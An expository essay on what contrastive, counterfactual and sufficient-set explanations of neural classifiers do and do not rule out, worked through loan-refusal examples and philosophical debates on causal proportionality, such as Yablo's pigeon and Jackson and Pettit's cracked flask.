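# What contrastive and counterfactual explanations of neural classifiers rule out

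## What an explanation of a classifier says and what it leaves unsaid

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations both explain a single output of a machine-learning system, such as the refusal of a loan. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the system to give another output. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this outcome rather than that one?" Both tend to be short. If a bank refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's employment contract was too short, the applicant may well conclude that nothing else stood in the way. Whether that conclusion follows from the bank's words depends on the kind of explanation and on how the classifier works.

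A classifier is a function that takes a list of features and returns a score for each of several labels. A feature is one piece of the input, such as an income figure, a word or a group of pixels. The label with the highest score is the output. A neural classifier computes the scores by passing the features through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training sets the numbers in those units so that the scores fit a large collection of labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the classifier gave a particular output. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that there may be millions of them, all interdependent.

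People want explanations of classifiers for different purposes. Developers want to know whether the system works as intended, and regulators want to know whether it complies with equality law. A person affected by a decision wants to know whether the treatment was fair, or what to do differently next time. Many of these questions concern a single decision, and the usual tools explain single decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that such a local explanation holds for that decision and is not evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust.

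### Four explanations of one refusal

A bank could use a classifier with three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a long employment contract, whether her income is high, and whether she applied online rather than on paper. Each yes earns one point. The classifier outputs "approve" for two or more points and "refuse" for fewer. Real networks are far more complicated, but a network can compute this rule, and with only eight possible inputs a reader can check every claim about it. An applicant with a high income and a short contract who applies on paper gets one point, so the bank refuses her.

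A feature attribution scores each feature's contribution to the output relative to a reference point. If half of all applicants have each favourable value, the average total is 1.5 points. Against that average, her short contract contributes −0.5, her paper form −0.5 and her high income +0.5. These add up to −0.5, the gap between her one point and the average. The scores cover all three features but not the threshold, so she cannot tell from them whether one change or two would have reversed the refusal. Nor does a negative contribution from a feature's current value establish what would happen if the value rose, as Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) stress in *Explanation Navigator*. For example, a network's score can be lower in the middle of a feature's range than at either end.

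One counterfactual explanation is "had your contract been long, the bank would have approved the loan". That is true, since she would have had two points. "Had you applied online, the bank would have approved the loan" is just as true. Each names a minimal change set, a smallest set of features that can change the output when they are changed. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen, and they note that two fields use it differently. A statistician estimating a drug's effect fixes the "if" and asks for the "then", while someone explaining a classifier fixes the "then" and searches for an "if", of which there may be several. The first such explanations, from 2014, were for web pages that a model had labelled as adult content, and listed the words whose removal would have changed the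 label. Sandra Wachter and colleagues later applied the idea to tabular data.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) is the standard reference on contrastive explanation and draws on more than 250 publications, largely from the social sciences. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and reports that people ask why one event happened instead of another. The event that happened is the fact, and the other is the foil. When a classifier has two labels, there is only one foil, and the contrastive answer ("refused rather than approved, because the contract was short") is close to the counterfactual. If there is a third label, "refer to a loan officer", then "why refused rather than referred?" may have a different answer from "why refused rather than approved?"

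The fourth kind instead identifies features that were enough to fix the output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines a set of features *S* as sufficient for a classifier *f* and an actual input *x* if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x′* that agrees with *x* on *S*. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. For the refused applicant, the short contract and the paper form make up a minimal sufficient set, because with both she has at most one point, whatever her income, and neither would have been enough alone.

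A set of features *T* is a change set if some input that differs from *x* only on *T* gets another label. Every change set must share a feature with every sufficient set. If *T* shared none with a sufficient set *S*, it would be possible to change the label by altering *T* while leaving *S* untouched, which contradicts the sufficiency of *S*.

A set is "minimal" here if every feature in it is needed, though other minimal sets may exist and some may be smaller. *FAME* (2026) gives an example in which the second and third features together form one minimal sufficient set and the first feature alone forms another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives a more practical example, in which a network labels a credit applicant high-risk. The applicant lacks a high income, has high expenses and has borrowed without security. If the features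 do not influence one another, any two of these facts are enough to guarantee the label, so there are three minimal sufficient sets. Changing both facts in any of these pairs is also one of the smallest changes that would make the applicant low-risk. A tool that reports only one pair is correct but omits two equally valid explanations.

The guarantee often has a limited range as well. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) both define sufficiency for inputs within a fixed distance of the actual one. Within that distance, changing the remaining features does not change the label, but larger changes might. "Sufficient" in this sense therefore does not mean that the label would stay the same whatever values the other features took.

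### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Suppose a bank used paper application forms mostly during a recession, when many of its borrowers defaulted, and moved online afterwards. Paper forms are then correlated with default in the bank's records, so a network trained on those records will score paper applications lower, even though the form didn't cause anyone to default. The form is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no proper connection with what the label means.

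The "paper" entry in this loan application is a cause of the classifier's refusal, because changing it to "online" and leaving the rest alone changes the output. This doesn't show that applying on paper causes borrowers to default, since a feature can affect the classifier's output without affecting whether borrowers default.

Researchers on explainable AI (XAI) often remind one another to distinguish explaining a model's prediction from explaining the thing predicted. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction "crucial but easily overlooked", and *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) traces much confusion in the field to uncertainty over which of the two is to be explained. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) represents the model as a function from inputs to output, and the part of the world that the function is about as a separate causal model.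 In XAI research, "explanation" generally refers to how a model works and not to how the world works (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026), though an applicant reading a refusal letter has no reason to know this.

Changing a classifier's input and observing its output shows how the model behaves, but *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) concludes that the effect does not in general indicate causality in real life. In hiring examples from Shmueli and colleagues, whether race affects the chance of an interview is a question about the world, while whether mentioning Python on a résumé would have changed the prediction to "invited" is a question about the model. Confusing the two leads to bad advice, since people may change things that don't affect the outcome the model is meant to predict. The refused applicant can get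 her loan by reapplying online, but she will be as likely to repay it as before. The same counterfactual is useful to the developer because it shows that the model uses the application method as a shortcut.

The two questions are connected when features influence one another. In the credit example above, no single change reverses the applicant's rejection if each feature varies independently. If the calculation includes causal links between features, income alone counts as a cause, because changing it also changes other features. The right answer depends on whether changing income means editing a field on a form or earning more money.

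Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, objects to the word "cause" even for the first question, because a classifier is an abstract mathematical object. On this view, causal processes occur in the chips that run the classifier, but the function itself contains no causes, just as addition contains none. Buijsman still accepts that outputs depend on inputs, in the sense that the output could have been different if the input had been, and that explanations show this dependence. The arguments about what an explanation excludes need only this dependence, so "cause of the output" can be shorthand for a feature that the output depends on, at least under some settings of the other features.

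### What an unnamed cause leaves the reader to think

Most explanations name some features and omit the rest. Miller observes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes from many. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, find the same selectivity in counterfactual explanations and in the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires, which both highlight the features deemed most relevant and withhold others. What can a reader conclude about the withheld features?

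Ordinary questions raise the same problem. If someone asks "Who passed?" and hears "Ava", in many settings they will conclude that nobody else did. This is the exhaustive reading, which assumes that an answer names everything relevant. People do not always read answers this way. Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, contrast the examination case with "Who has a light?", answered by "John". Nobody infers that John is the only one with a light, because the asker needs only one. The exhaustive reading can also apply to only some people. If Mr Smith asks who was at yesterday's meeting and is interested in his own staff, "John and Mary" implies that no other employees were there but leaves open whether any outsiders were.

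Schulz and van Rooij treat the exhaustive reading as a conversational implicature, which a hearer infers from a cooperative speaker's choice of words. A speaker can take such an inference back by adding "and so did Ben" to "Ava passed", but adding it to "only Ava passed" produces a contradiction. The inference also depends on what the speaker knows, so a hearer told "Ava, as far as I know" can conclude only that the speaker knows of nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a rival tradition in which the question itself stands for its true exhaustive answer. On that theory, if Ben passed too, the reply "Ava" is true but doesn't fully answer the question.

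An explainer who leaves out a cause may therefore have denied it, suggested that it is absent, or said nothing about it. She has denied it if her words could not be true with that cause present ("the contract was the only reason"). She has suggested that it is absent if a reader would naturally infer this but she could add the cause without contradicting herself. The man who points to John's lighter, for example, has said nothing about anyone else's.

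An explanation that uses the word "because" leaves open whether there were other causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss a case in which Alice comes home tanned. Bob knows that either a sunny stay in Rome or a visit to a tanning salon would have been enough to tan her, and Alice tells him "because I was in Rome". Her answer is literally true if she was in sunny Rome, whether or not she also went to the salon. If she did both, her tan had two causes, each sufficient on its own. Bob may now think the salon less likely, but he would be inferring this from Alice's choice of words, which do not entail it. An explanation's wording can also suggest too much about the cause it names. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, notes that explaining a peck by a "scarlet"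 patch might make one think the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson one.

The wording of counterfactual explanations encourages a version of this inference. If Bob is asked whether Mary will win and replies "Yes, if John doesn't realize that she is bluffing", hearers tend to take "if" to mean "if and only if". The explanation "The bank would have approved the loan if your contract had been long" has the same form. Read as "only if", it is false for the applicant above, who could have got the loan by applying online instead.

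Her four explanations differ in what they strictly exclude:

| Explanation | What follows from it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution: contract −0.5, form −0.5, income +0.5 | Her income did not pull her below the average | Which changes would have reversed the refusal |
| Counterfactual: approval, had the contract been long | She did not need to change anything else as well | Whether a different change would have worked alone |
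| Contrastive: refused rather than approved because the contract was short | The contract made a difference between the two outcomes | Whether the form made one too |
| Minimal sufficient set: short contract and paper form | No change of income could have helped while those two stayed | Whether other sets were sufficient (in her case, none without these two) |

There is some evidence that readers infer what an explanation leaves unsaid. Xuan and colleagues trained a small neural network to score requests for a higher credit-card limit and showed nine people without machine-learning training three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones for the original score, which a counterfactual does not establish. One participant had guessed from another chart that the applicant's number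 of loans had helped the score, and took its absence from the counterfactual as confirmation. Nine interviews is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately asked questions that the explanation shown could not answer, which encourages guessing.

In a larger study with similar results, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on explanations of simpler, transparent models. Participants understood feature-importance explanations better than counterfactual ones, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from them. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognized the explanations' limits.

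## The pigeon trained on red: how specific a cause should be

An explanation can mislead by leaving something out, or by describing a cause in too much or too little detail. Philosophers usually illustrate the problem of detail with a pigeon from Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper on whether mental states cause actions. The pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet patch, and she pecks.

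Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red, pecks at a scarlet patch. Anything scarlet is also red and coloured, so her peck could be explained by any of these three properties. As McDonnell explains in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* (2015), each explanation leaves a hearer with different beliefs about patches that Sophie never saw. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at a crimson patch. "Because it was coloured" wrongly suggests that she might have pecked at a blue or green one. "Because it was red" correctly suggests that she would have pecked at crimson but not at blue or green.

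How much detail a cause needs depends on the effect. A second pigeon in the literature, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things. Someone told that Alice pecked "because the patch was red" would wrongly expect her to peck at crimson too, so "scarlet" is the better answer. This also applies to properties other than colour. In McDonnell's version the patch is a triangle, but Sophie pecks at red things of any shape, so mentioning the triangle adds detail that made no difference.

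### Neither too much detail nor too little

Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when its description has neither more nor less detail than made a difference. The survey article *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out the definition he gave in 1997, which rests on the idea of screening off. One event *c* screens off another event *c\** from an effect *e* if *e* would still have occurred had *c* occurred without *c\**. If the patch had been red without being scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being red screens off its being scarlet. Yablo then defines three terms:

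- *c* is **enough** for *e* if *c* screens off every more specific version of itself from *e*.
- *c* is **required** for *e* if no more general version of *c* screens it off from *e*.
- *c* is **proportional** to *e* if it is both enough and required.

The patch's being red is both required and enough for Sophie to peck. Its being scarlet is enough but not required, because she would still have pecked if it had been another shade of red. Its being coloured is not enough, because she would not have pecked at a patch of another colour.

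Christian List and Peter Menzies reach the same verdict without comparing more and less specific versions of a cause. They call a cause proportional if the effect occurs in every relevant situation where the cause is present and in none where it is absent. "Scarlet" fails because Sophie also pecks at crimson, and "coloured" fails because she ignores blue. Michael Strevens instead takes the proportional cause to be the most general condition that still suffices for the effect.

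Numbers raise the same problem as colours. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, a platform that can carry up to 1,000 kg collapses under a load of 1,600 kg. "The load was 1,600 kg" is like "scarlet", and "the load was more than 1,000 kg" is like "red". Someone who contrasts 1,600 kg with every other weight, and expects a collapse only at 1,600 kg, will be wrong about a load of 1,200 kg. Someone who considers only 1,600 kg and 800 kg will be right about both but have no prediction for other loads.

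A third option is to record the exact weight and add the rule that the platform collapses above 1,000 kg. This is accurate for every load, though it draws many distinctions that make no difference to the outcome. Woodward originally counted these extra distinctions as a fault but later stopped. An exact figure does little harm when the rule comes with it, but it causes problems when a hearer gets the figure alone.

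### Three diagnoses of what is wrong with "scarlet"

Philosophers who prefer "red" to "scarlet" disagree about what is wrong with "scarlet". On one view, a cause must be proportional to its effect, so it is false that Sophie pecked because the patch was scarlet. Many writers, including Woodward in the blog post *Proportionality*, credit this view to Yablo. *Part I* of the survey calls the attribution a mistake, since Yablo wrote that the more proportional candidate is normally preferable, not that it is the only cause. The survey names List and Menzies, and Strevens, as the view's prominent defenders.

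List and Menzies had reason to want this result because it means a person's intention can cause a movement even when a particular brain state is sufficient for that movement, which may seem to leave the intention no causal role. If causes must be proportional, the exact brain state is too specific to be the cause, just as "scarlet" is, because many other brain states could have realised the same intention and led to the same movement.

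A second view is that the claim about scarlet is true but explains less well. Woodward (2021), in a book chapter also called *Proportionality*, holds that proportionality comes in degrees and that a causal claim can be true without it. For Woodward, something is a cause if changing it in some way would change the effect. Scarlet is therefore a cause, because replacing the scarlet patch with a blue one would stop Sophie pecking. In his blog post, he says that the claim about "coloured" is false because it implies a dependence that does not exist, while the claim about "scarlet" omits part of a real dependence, since Sophie also pecks at other reds. Brad Weslake similarly treats proportionality as one of the things that make an explanation valuable.

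The third view is that "because it was scarlet" may be true but misleading. Thomas Bontly suggests that the preference for proportional causes comes from a rule described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. A hearer who expects speakers to follow this rule will assume that the shade mattered, because otherwise the speaker wouldn't have mentioned it.

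The first view would make most ordinary causal claims false. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but another lethal poison would also have killed him. His drinking hemlock was therefore not required for his death in Yablo's sense, and if causes must be proportional, it did not cause his death. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, adds that on this view a dog's bark could not have woken a baby if any loud noise would have done so. These results are awkward for the view's defenders, because philosophers test theories of causation against ordinary judgments like these.

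Jennifer McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that these claims are proportional once their context is clear. Someone who says that hemlock killed Socrates is comparing his drinking hemlock with his drinking no poison at all. Other poisons are not under discussion, and in the possibilities that are, he dies only if he drinks the hemlock. McDonnell doubts that such details matter, because people agree about the hemlock example without being told which other poisons were at hand. The story of Sophie doesn't mention a nearby crimson patch either. If an unmentioned crimson patch makes the claim about scarlet false, an unmentioned dose of arsenic should make the claim about hemlock false too.

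If proportionality is a matter of explanatory quality, we don't have to call the hemlock claim false. But "Socrates died because he drank some poison" is more proportional, and hardly anyone would think it a better explanation. Woodward can answer that other virtues may outweigh proportionality, as when a historian wants to know what actually happened in the cell. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us when "scarlet" will sound bad and when "hemlock" will sound fine, which the conversational view does more to explain.

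### A Danish passport and an implicature

Dean McHugh's *Are causes ever too strong?* (2020) takes an example from a local newspaper. A woman named Reyna was born in Bolton, England, but received a Danish passport because her mother was born in Copenhagen. Danish nationality law gives Copenhagen no special role, so a mother born in Aarhus would have done just as well. "Born in Copenhagen" is as over-specific as "scarlet", yet nobody reading the newspaper would object to it.

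McHugh's explanation starts from the idea that a less specific causal claim entails a more specific one, provided that the more specific cause was actually present. If Reyna has the passport because her mother was born in Denmark, and her mother was born in Copenhagen, then Reyna also has it because her mother was born in Copenhagen. Being born in Copenhagen entails being born in Denmark, so McHugh argues that "because" reverses the direction of entailment for the cause that follows it. "Every" does the same to the noun that follows it. "Every student passed" entails "every student over seventy passed", even though being a student over seventy entails being a student.

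In a later talk, *Exhaustification in the semantics of cause and because* (McHugh, 2021), he proposes a meaning for "because" that has this consequence. In its simplified form, "*E* because *C*" is true if *C* is true and two conditions hold:

1. In the circumstances, *C* guaranteed *E*.
2. If *C* had not been true, *E* might not have been true either.

If *C* meets both conditions for causing *E*, so does any more specific version of it, *C⁺*, that is also true. Every situation with *C⁺* is a situation with *C*, so if *C* guarantees *E*, then *C⁺* does too, which satisfies the first condition. If *C* meets the second condition, there is a possible situation in which *C* and *E* are both false. *C⁺* must also be false there, so without *C⁺* the effect might not have occurred.

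These results depend on the word "might" in the second condition. If the condition were instead that the effect *would* not have occurred without the cause, the Copenhagen claim would be false, because Reyna's mother could have been born in Aarhus. The "scarlet" claim would also be false, because of the crimson patch. So the disagreement over whether over-specific causes are causes is largely about how much "because" implies about situations in which the cause is absent.

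On McHugh's definition, "because it was red" is true of Sophie's peck. It entails "because it was scarlet", so that is true too. "Because it was coloured" is false, since colour alone did not guarantee a peck. Woodward agrees on both.

McHugh explains why "scarlet" misleads by appealing to the kind of inference hearers make from "some students passed" to "not all of them did". "All" would have been the stronger statement, so a hearer assumes that a speaker who chose "some" had a reason to avoid it. "Because it was red" is likewise stronger than "because it was scarlet". A hearer who notices that the speaker avoided the stronger claim will conclude that it is false and that redness was therefore not enough, which leads to the mistaken belief about crimson.

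The inference arises only if the hearer thinks the speaker might have made the general claim instead. Newspaper readers have no reason to compare Copenhagen with Denmark. McHugh tests this by changing the context. Suppose a man says he has a Danish passport because his father was born in Denmark, and asks a friend why she has one. If she answers "because my mother was born in *Copenhagen*", stressing the city, it sounds as though people born in Copenhagen enjoy some privilege. The facts about passports haven't changed, but the man has just made "Denmark" an obvious alternative. Philosophers discussing Sophie always put "red" next to "scarlet", which may be why "scarlet" sounds worse to them than "hemlock".

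McHugh applies the same account to causes that include irrelevant details. Suppose someone says that a light came on "because Alice flicked the switch and it was raining in New Zealand". McHugh counts the sentence as true, although it sounds wrong in any context. He argues that it sounds wrong because a hearer can always get a stronger alternative by deleting the part about the rain, and will infer that flicking the switch was not enough.

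His evidence comes from how people deny such sentences. Putting "I doubt that" in front of the padded sentence sounds odd unless the speaker stresses the words about rain. If the sentence were simply false, it should sound natural without the stress. "He didn't eat *some* of the cookies, he ate *all* of them" needs the same kind of stress. The speaker there is rejecting the suggestion that he ate only some, since someone who ate all the cookies did eat some.

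### Objections to the conversational view

Cathy Maslen's objection to Bontly's version is that a more specific causal claim may not be more informative. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "because it was red" tells a hearer that any shade of red would make the pigeon peck, and "because it was scarlet" does not. So a speaker who says "scarlet" hardly says too much about what causes a peck. This is a good objection to Bontly, but McHugh starts from the same observation and holds that the speaker who says "scarlet" has said too little.

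McHugh's account has its own difficulty with padded causes. Speakers can usually take an implicature back, and hearers don't normally draw one that everyone knows to be false. Yet the sentence about New Zealand still sounds odd when everyone knows that the switch was enough. McHugh accepts that his explanation works only if this implicature is obligatory and arises regardless of what people know. Some linguists believe such implicatures exist, but anyone who doesn't may find it simpler to call the sentence false.

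The computer scientist Joseph Halpern does exclude such sentences. His definition of causation, which also appears in work on explaining classifiers, has a minimality condition that removes unneeded parts of a cause. Under this condition, if dropping a lit match caused a forest fire, then dropping the match and sneezing did not. McHugh's counterexample is a committee that passes a proposal only if its chairperson and the company's chief executive both approve. Both vote yes. "The proposal passed because the chairperson and the chief executive voted yes" is a good explanation, but Halpern's definition makes it false because each vote counts as a cause by itself.

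The example shows that minimality is a poor guide to the ordinary meaning of "because". It may still be a sensible rule for an explanation tool, since a reader who knows that the tool removes every unneeded feature can trust that each remaining feature was needed.

All three diagnoses rest mainly on philosophers' and linguists' own sense of which sentences sound right. Woodward wrote in his blog post that he knew of very little systematic research on how people in general judge claims like the ones about "scarlet" and "red". He mentions one exception, a series of experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng from 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgments.

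### How the alternatives change the verdict

A preference for general causes needs a limit. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red patch, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation" is more general than "a red patch" and still sufficient, so it seems to be the better cause under the definitions above. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reviews several ways to avoid this result. One is to accept less proportionality in exchange for more natural categories. Another is to prefer causes whose different forms resemble one another, although some philosophers accept disjunctive causes in certain cases.

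A further proposal, which develops a suggestion in Yablo's early work, makes proportionality relative to a set of candidate causes. Whether a cause is required or enough then depends only on the more general and more specific versions in that set. "Drinking hemlock" is a proportional cause of Socrates' death if the set contains nothing more general, but it no longer is if the set also contains "drinking poison". Hearers usually choose whichever set makes the speaker's claim true, as they do with other unstated assumptions.

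This explains a change of mind that is hard to explain with the simpler theories. People accept "the platform collapsed because the load was 1,600 kg" until someone offers "because it was more than 1,000 kg". The first answer then seems worse because the second speaker has enlarged the set of candidates. One worry is that a suitable choice of set can protect almost any over-specific claim. The reply is that the purpose of the inquiry makes some sets better than others. An engineer who wants to prevent another collapse should include the 1,000 kg threshold, while a historian may have good reason to keep to hemlock.

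McDonald instead restricts which situations count as possible. She imagines a pigeon living near a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan. If the chip the pigeon pecked had not been scarlet, it would have been cyan, and the pigeon would not have pecked it. The explanation "because it was scarlet" is then proportional, since there are no crimson chips, which the pigeon would also have pecked.

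The same approach can rescue even "coloured". Suppose that every patch Sophie might have seen was either scarlet or completely transparent. All the coloured patches are then scarlet, and she pecks at each of them and at none of the others. The table applies List and Menzies' test to the three answers:

| Patches Sophie might have seen | "Scarlet" | "Red" | "Coloured" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every colour | Fails: she also pecks at crimson | Passes | Fails: she ignores blue |
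| Scarlet and cyan only | Passes | Passes | Fails: she ignores cyan |
| Scarlet and transparent only | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Sophie's training is the same in every row. If only scarlet and transparent patches are available, "because it was coloured" won't mislead a listener about any patch that could turn up in the room. But a listener who later tries a blue patch will wrongly expect Sophie to peck at it. An explanation can be accurate for the alternatives its author had in mind and still mislead someone who applies it to others, and its wording rarely indicates what those alternatives were.

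### From "scarlet" to "income = 25,000"

Explanations of classifiers often cite a feature together with its exact value. Suppose a bank's classifier receives an applicant's income, savings and age as inputs. It doubles the income, adds the savings and approves the loan if the total is at least 100,000. Age has no effect. The application form accepts incomes up to 200,000 and savings up to 60,000. A 40-year-old applicant with an income of 25,000 and savings of 10,000 gets a total of 60,000, and the bank refuses her.

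Her income alone does not guarantee the refusal, because with savings of 60,000 she would have reached 110,000. Her savings alone do not guarantee it either, because a higher income could have made up the difference. Together they guarantee it, whatever her age, so they form the minimal sufficient set. A tool that reports this set would print "income = 25,000 and savings = 10,000".

The tool has removed the irrelevant feature but kept irrelevant precision in the other two. McHugh shows that Halpern's minimality condition likewise excludes unneeded variables but not unneeded detail in a variable's value.

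The applicant may conclude that an income of 26,000 would have been enough. But that would have brought her total to 62,000, and she would still have been refused. Like the crimson patch in the pigeon example, an income of 26,000 differs from the actual value but leads to the same result. McHugh's account suggests when her inference would be justified. If a loan officer could have said "your income was below 45,000" but chose to say "25,000", the applicant has some reason to think that the exact figure mattered. She has no such reason if the figure came from a tool that can print only exact values, because the tool could not have given a range. But an applicant who receives the tool's output in a letter is unlikely to know about this limitation.

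Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev, João Marques-Silva and others have proposed "inflated" explanations to deal with this. An inflated explanation gives each feature in a sufficient set a range of values that includes the actual one. As long as these features stay within their ranges, the output stays the same, whatever values the other features take. This resembles Strevens' idea of the most general condition that still suffices.

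To compute the ranges, a program can start from a minimal sufficient set and widen the range of one feature at a time. After each step, it checks whether any input within the wider range gets a different label. If so, it undoes the step; otherwise, it keeps the wider range and tries to go further. When it cannot widen that feature's range any more, it moves on to the next feature. For a decision tree, the program only needs to try the thresholds in the tree. For a neural network, each check requires proving that every input in a region gets the same label, which can take a lot of computation.

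For the refused applicant, the program might begin with income and hold savings at 10,000. The bank refuses if twice the income plus 10,000 is less than 100,000, so the income can be anything below 45,000. The program can then widen the range of savings down to zero, but not above 10,000, because twice an income just under 45,000 is almost 90,000 and any higher savings could bring the total to 100,000. The result is "income below 45,000 and savings of at most 10,000".

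If the program begins with savings instead, it holds income at 25,000, which contributes 50,000, so savings can be anything below 50,000. Any income above 25,000 could then lead to approval, so the program can only extend the income range downward. The result is "income of at most 25,000 and savings below 50,000".

Both explanations are correct, and widening any range in either would include an applicant whom the bank would approve. But the first is more helpful to this applicant because it shows her that a small raise would not have changed the decision. The second still has 25,000 as its upper limit for income, so she may make the same mistake as before. A program that inflates explanations can reintroduce the error it was meant to remove if it takes the features in a different order.

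This is because separate ranges for two features describe a rectangle, while the combinations of income and savings that this bank refuses lie below a sloping line. The only condition that covers exactly those combinations is the bank's whole rule, "twice the income plus the savings is less than 100,000". For a network with thousands of features, the equivalent would be a description of everything the network refuses, which would be no more useful than a list of everything that makes Sophie peck.

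An inflated explanation therefore cannot be fully general, and readers can easily misread its limits. A reader who takes "if" to mean "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection, may think "refused if your income is below 45,000 and your savings are at most 10,000" means that anyone outside those ranges gets the loan. But an applicant with an income of 45,000 and savings of 5,000 is outside them and is still refused, because her total is only 95,000.

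## The cracked flask: answers that do not say which cause it was

"Income below 45,000" is less exact than "income = 25,000", but both identify the feature responsible. Other explanations identify only the kind of thing that caused the outcome, not which particular thing it was. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit examined such explanations in a series of papers around 1990.

In one of their cases, a sealed glass flask cracks as the water in it boils. An observer who could follow every molecule might explain the crack by naming one molecule, which hit a bond in the glass with enough momentum to break it. Everyone else would say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. (The single molecule is a simplification, since in a real flask vast numbers of them press on the glass together.)

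Jackson and Pettit call the answer about the molecule a process explanation, because it names what directly cracked the glass. "The water was boiling" is a program explanation. Boiling is a state of the water as a whole, and it ensured, almost certainly, that some molecule would hit some bond hard enough, without itself striking the glass. The term "program" comes from computing, where running a program ensures that the right electrical events take place, although the program does not push electrons around the chip.

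Someone who knows only which molecule cracked the flask knows what happened, but may think the flask would have survived if that molecule had missed. The fact that the water was boiling shows that another molecule would soon have cracked it, but not where the glass broke. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a similar example from Hilary Putnam, in which a square peg doesn't fit a round hole. The exact arrangement of the peg's particles guarantees that it won't fit, but a person told only about the particles could miss that any other square peg of that size wouldn't fit either.

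### Four kinds of indefinite answer

It would be easy to call "the water was boiling" vague, but that word covers at least four different things.

- A **general** answer describes a state that could have come about in many ways. "The water was boiling" is general, though there is nothing unclear about whether it is true.
- A **disjunctive** answer lists alternatives: "molecule A or molecule B broke the bond".
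- An answer with **borderline cases** uses a word without a sharp limit. If the water was at 60 °C, it may be unclear whether "the water was very hot" is true, even to someone holding the thermometer.
- An answer is **indeterminate** if there is no fact about which cause it was. Suppose two people each pay £50 into an empty bank account, and someone then spends £50 from it on a flask. Nothing settles whose money paid for the flask.

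More investigation might turn a general or disjunctive answer into a specific one, but a borderline case requires a decision about how to use the word. If the answer is indeterminate, insisting on a specific cause will produce an invented one.

### Any information about the causes

David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and that naming a particular cause is only one way to do so. His reason is that an ordinary event has many causes. A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own, including the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list them all, so every explanation is partial.

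Another way to explain an event is to say that its causal history includes an event of a certain kind. On this view, "the water was boiling" explains the crack because it tells us that the history includes some sufficiently energetic molecule. Lewis also counts negative information. If someone asks why a CIA agent was present when a foreign leader dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains it by ruling out a plot. Even the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" rules out the possibility that opium merchants were selling an inert substance and secretly giving each buyer a real sleeping drug.

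Bradford Skow's encyclopedia article *Causal explanation* describes Lewis's test for a partial answer. A complete hypothesis about an event has the form "these things were its causes, and nothing else was". A statement is a partial answer if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis. Similarly, "Some people from Massachusetts came" is a partial answer to "Who came to the party?" because it rules out some guest lists.

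By this test, "the contract was too short" rules out every complete hypothesis that leaves out the short contract, but none that adds other causes to it. The bank could rule out some of those by giving negative information in Lewis's sense, such as "your age played no part".

Skow objects that the test may count too many statements as explanations. If someone breaks a window with a bat, "the window broke because there are no ghosts" passes, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped. Lewis's defenders can say that the sentence sounds false only because everyone already knows that no ghost was involved. That defence does not work for "this radium atom decayed because its decay was uncaused", which might be news to the hearer but still doesn't seem to explain anything.

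James Woodward's theory of explanation avoids both problems. It requires an explanation to convey how the event could have been different. Skow worries that this requirement is too strong. Suppose the person with the bat had confederates who would have broken the window in the same way if he had deviated from their plan. Suppose also that the person who asks why it broke knows nothing about them. "The window broke because he hit it" still seems to explain the breaking, though it doesn't show how to prevent it.

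The other molecules in the flask are like the confederates. Naming the molecule that broke the bond identifies a cause but not a way to save the flask, because if that molecule had been stopped, another would have cracked it. Naming the boiling is less specific, but on Woodward's theory it explains more, because it shows that turning down the heat would have saved the flask.

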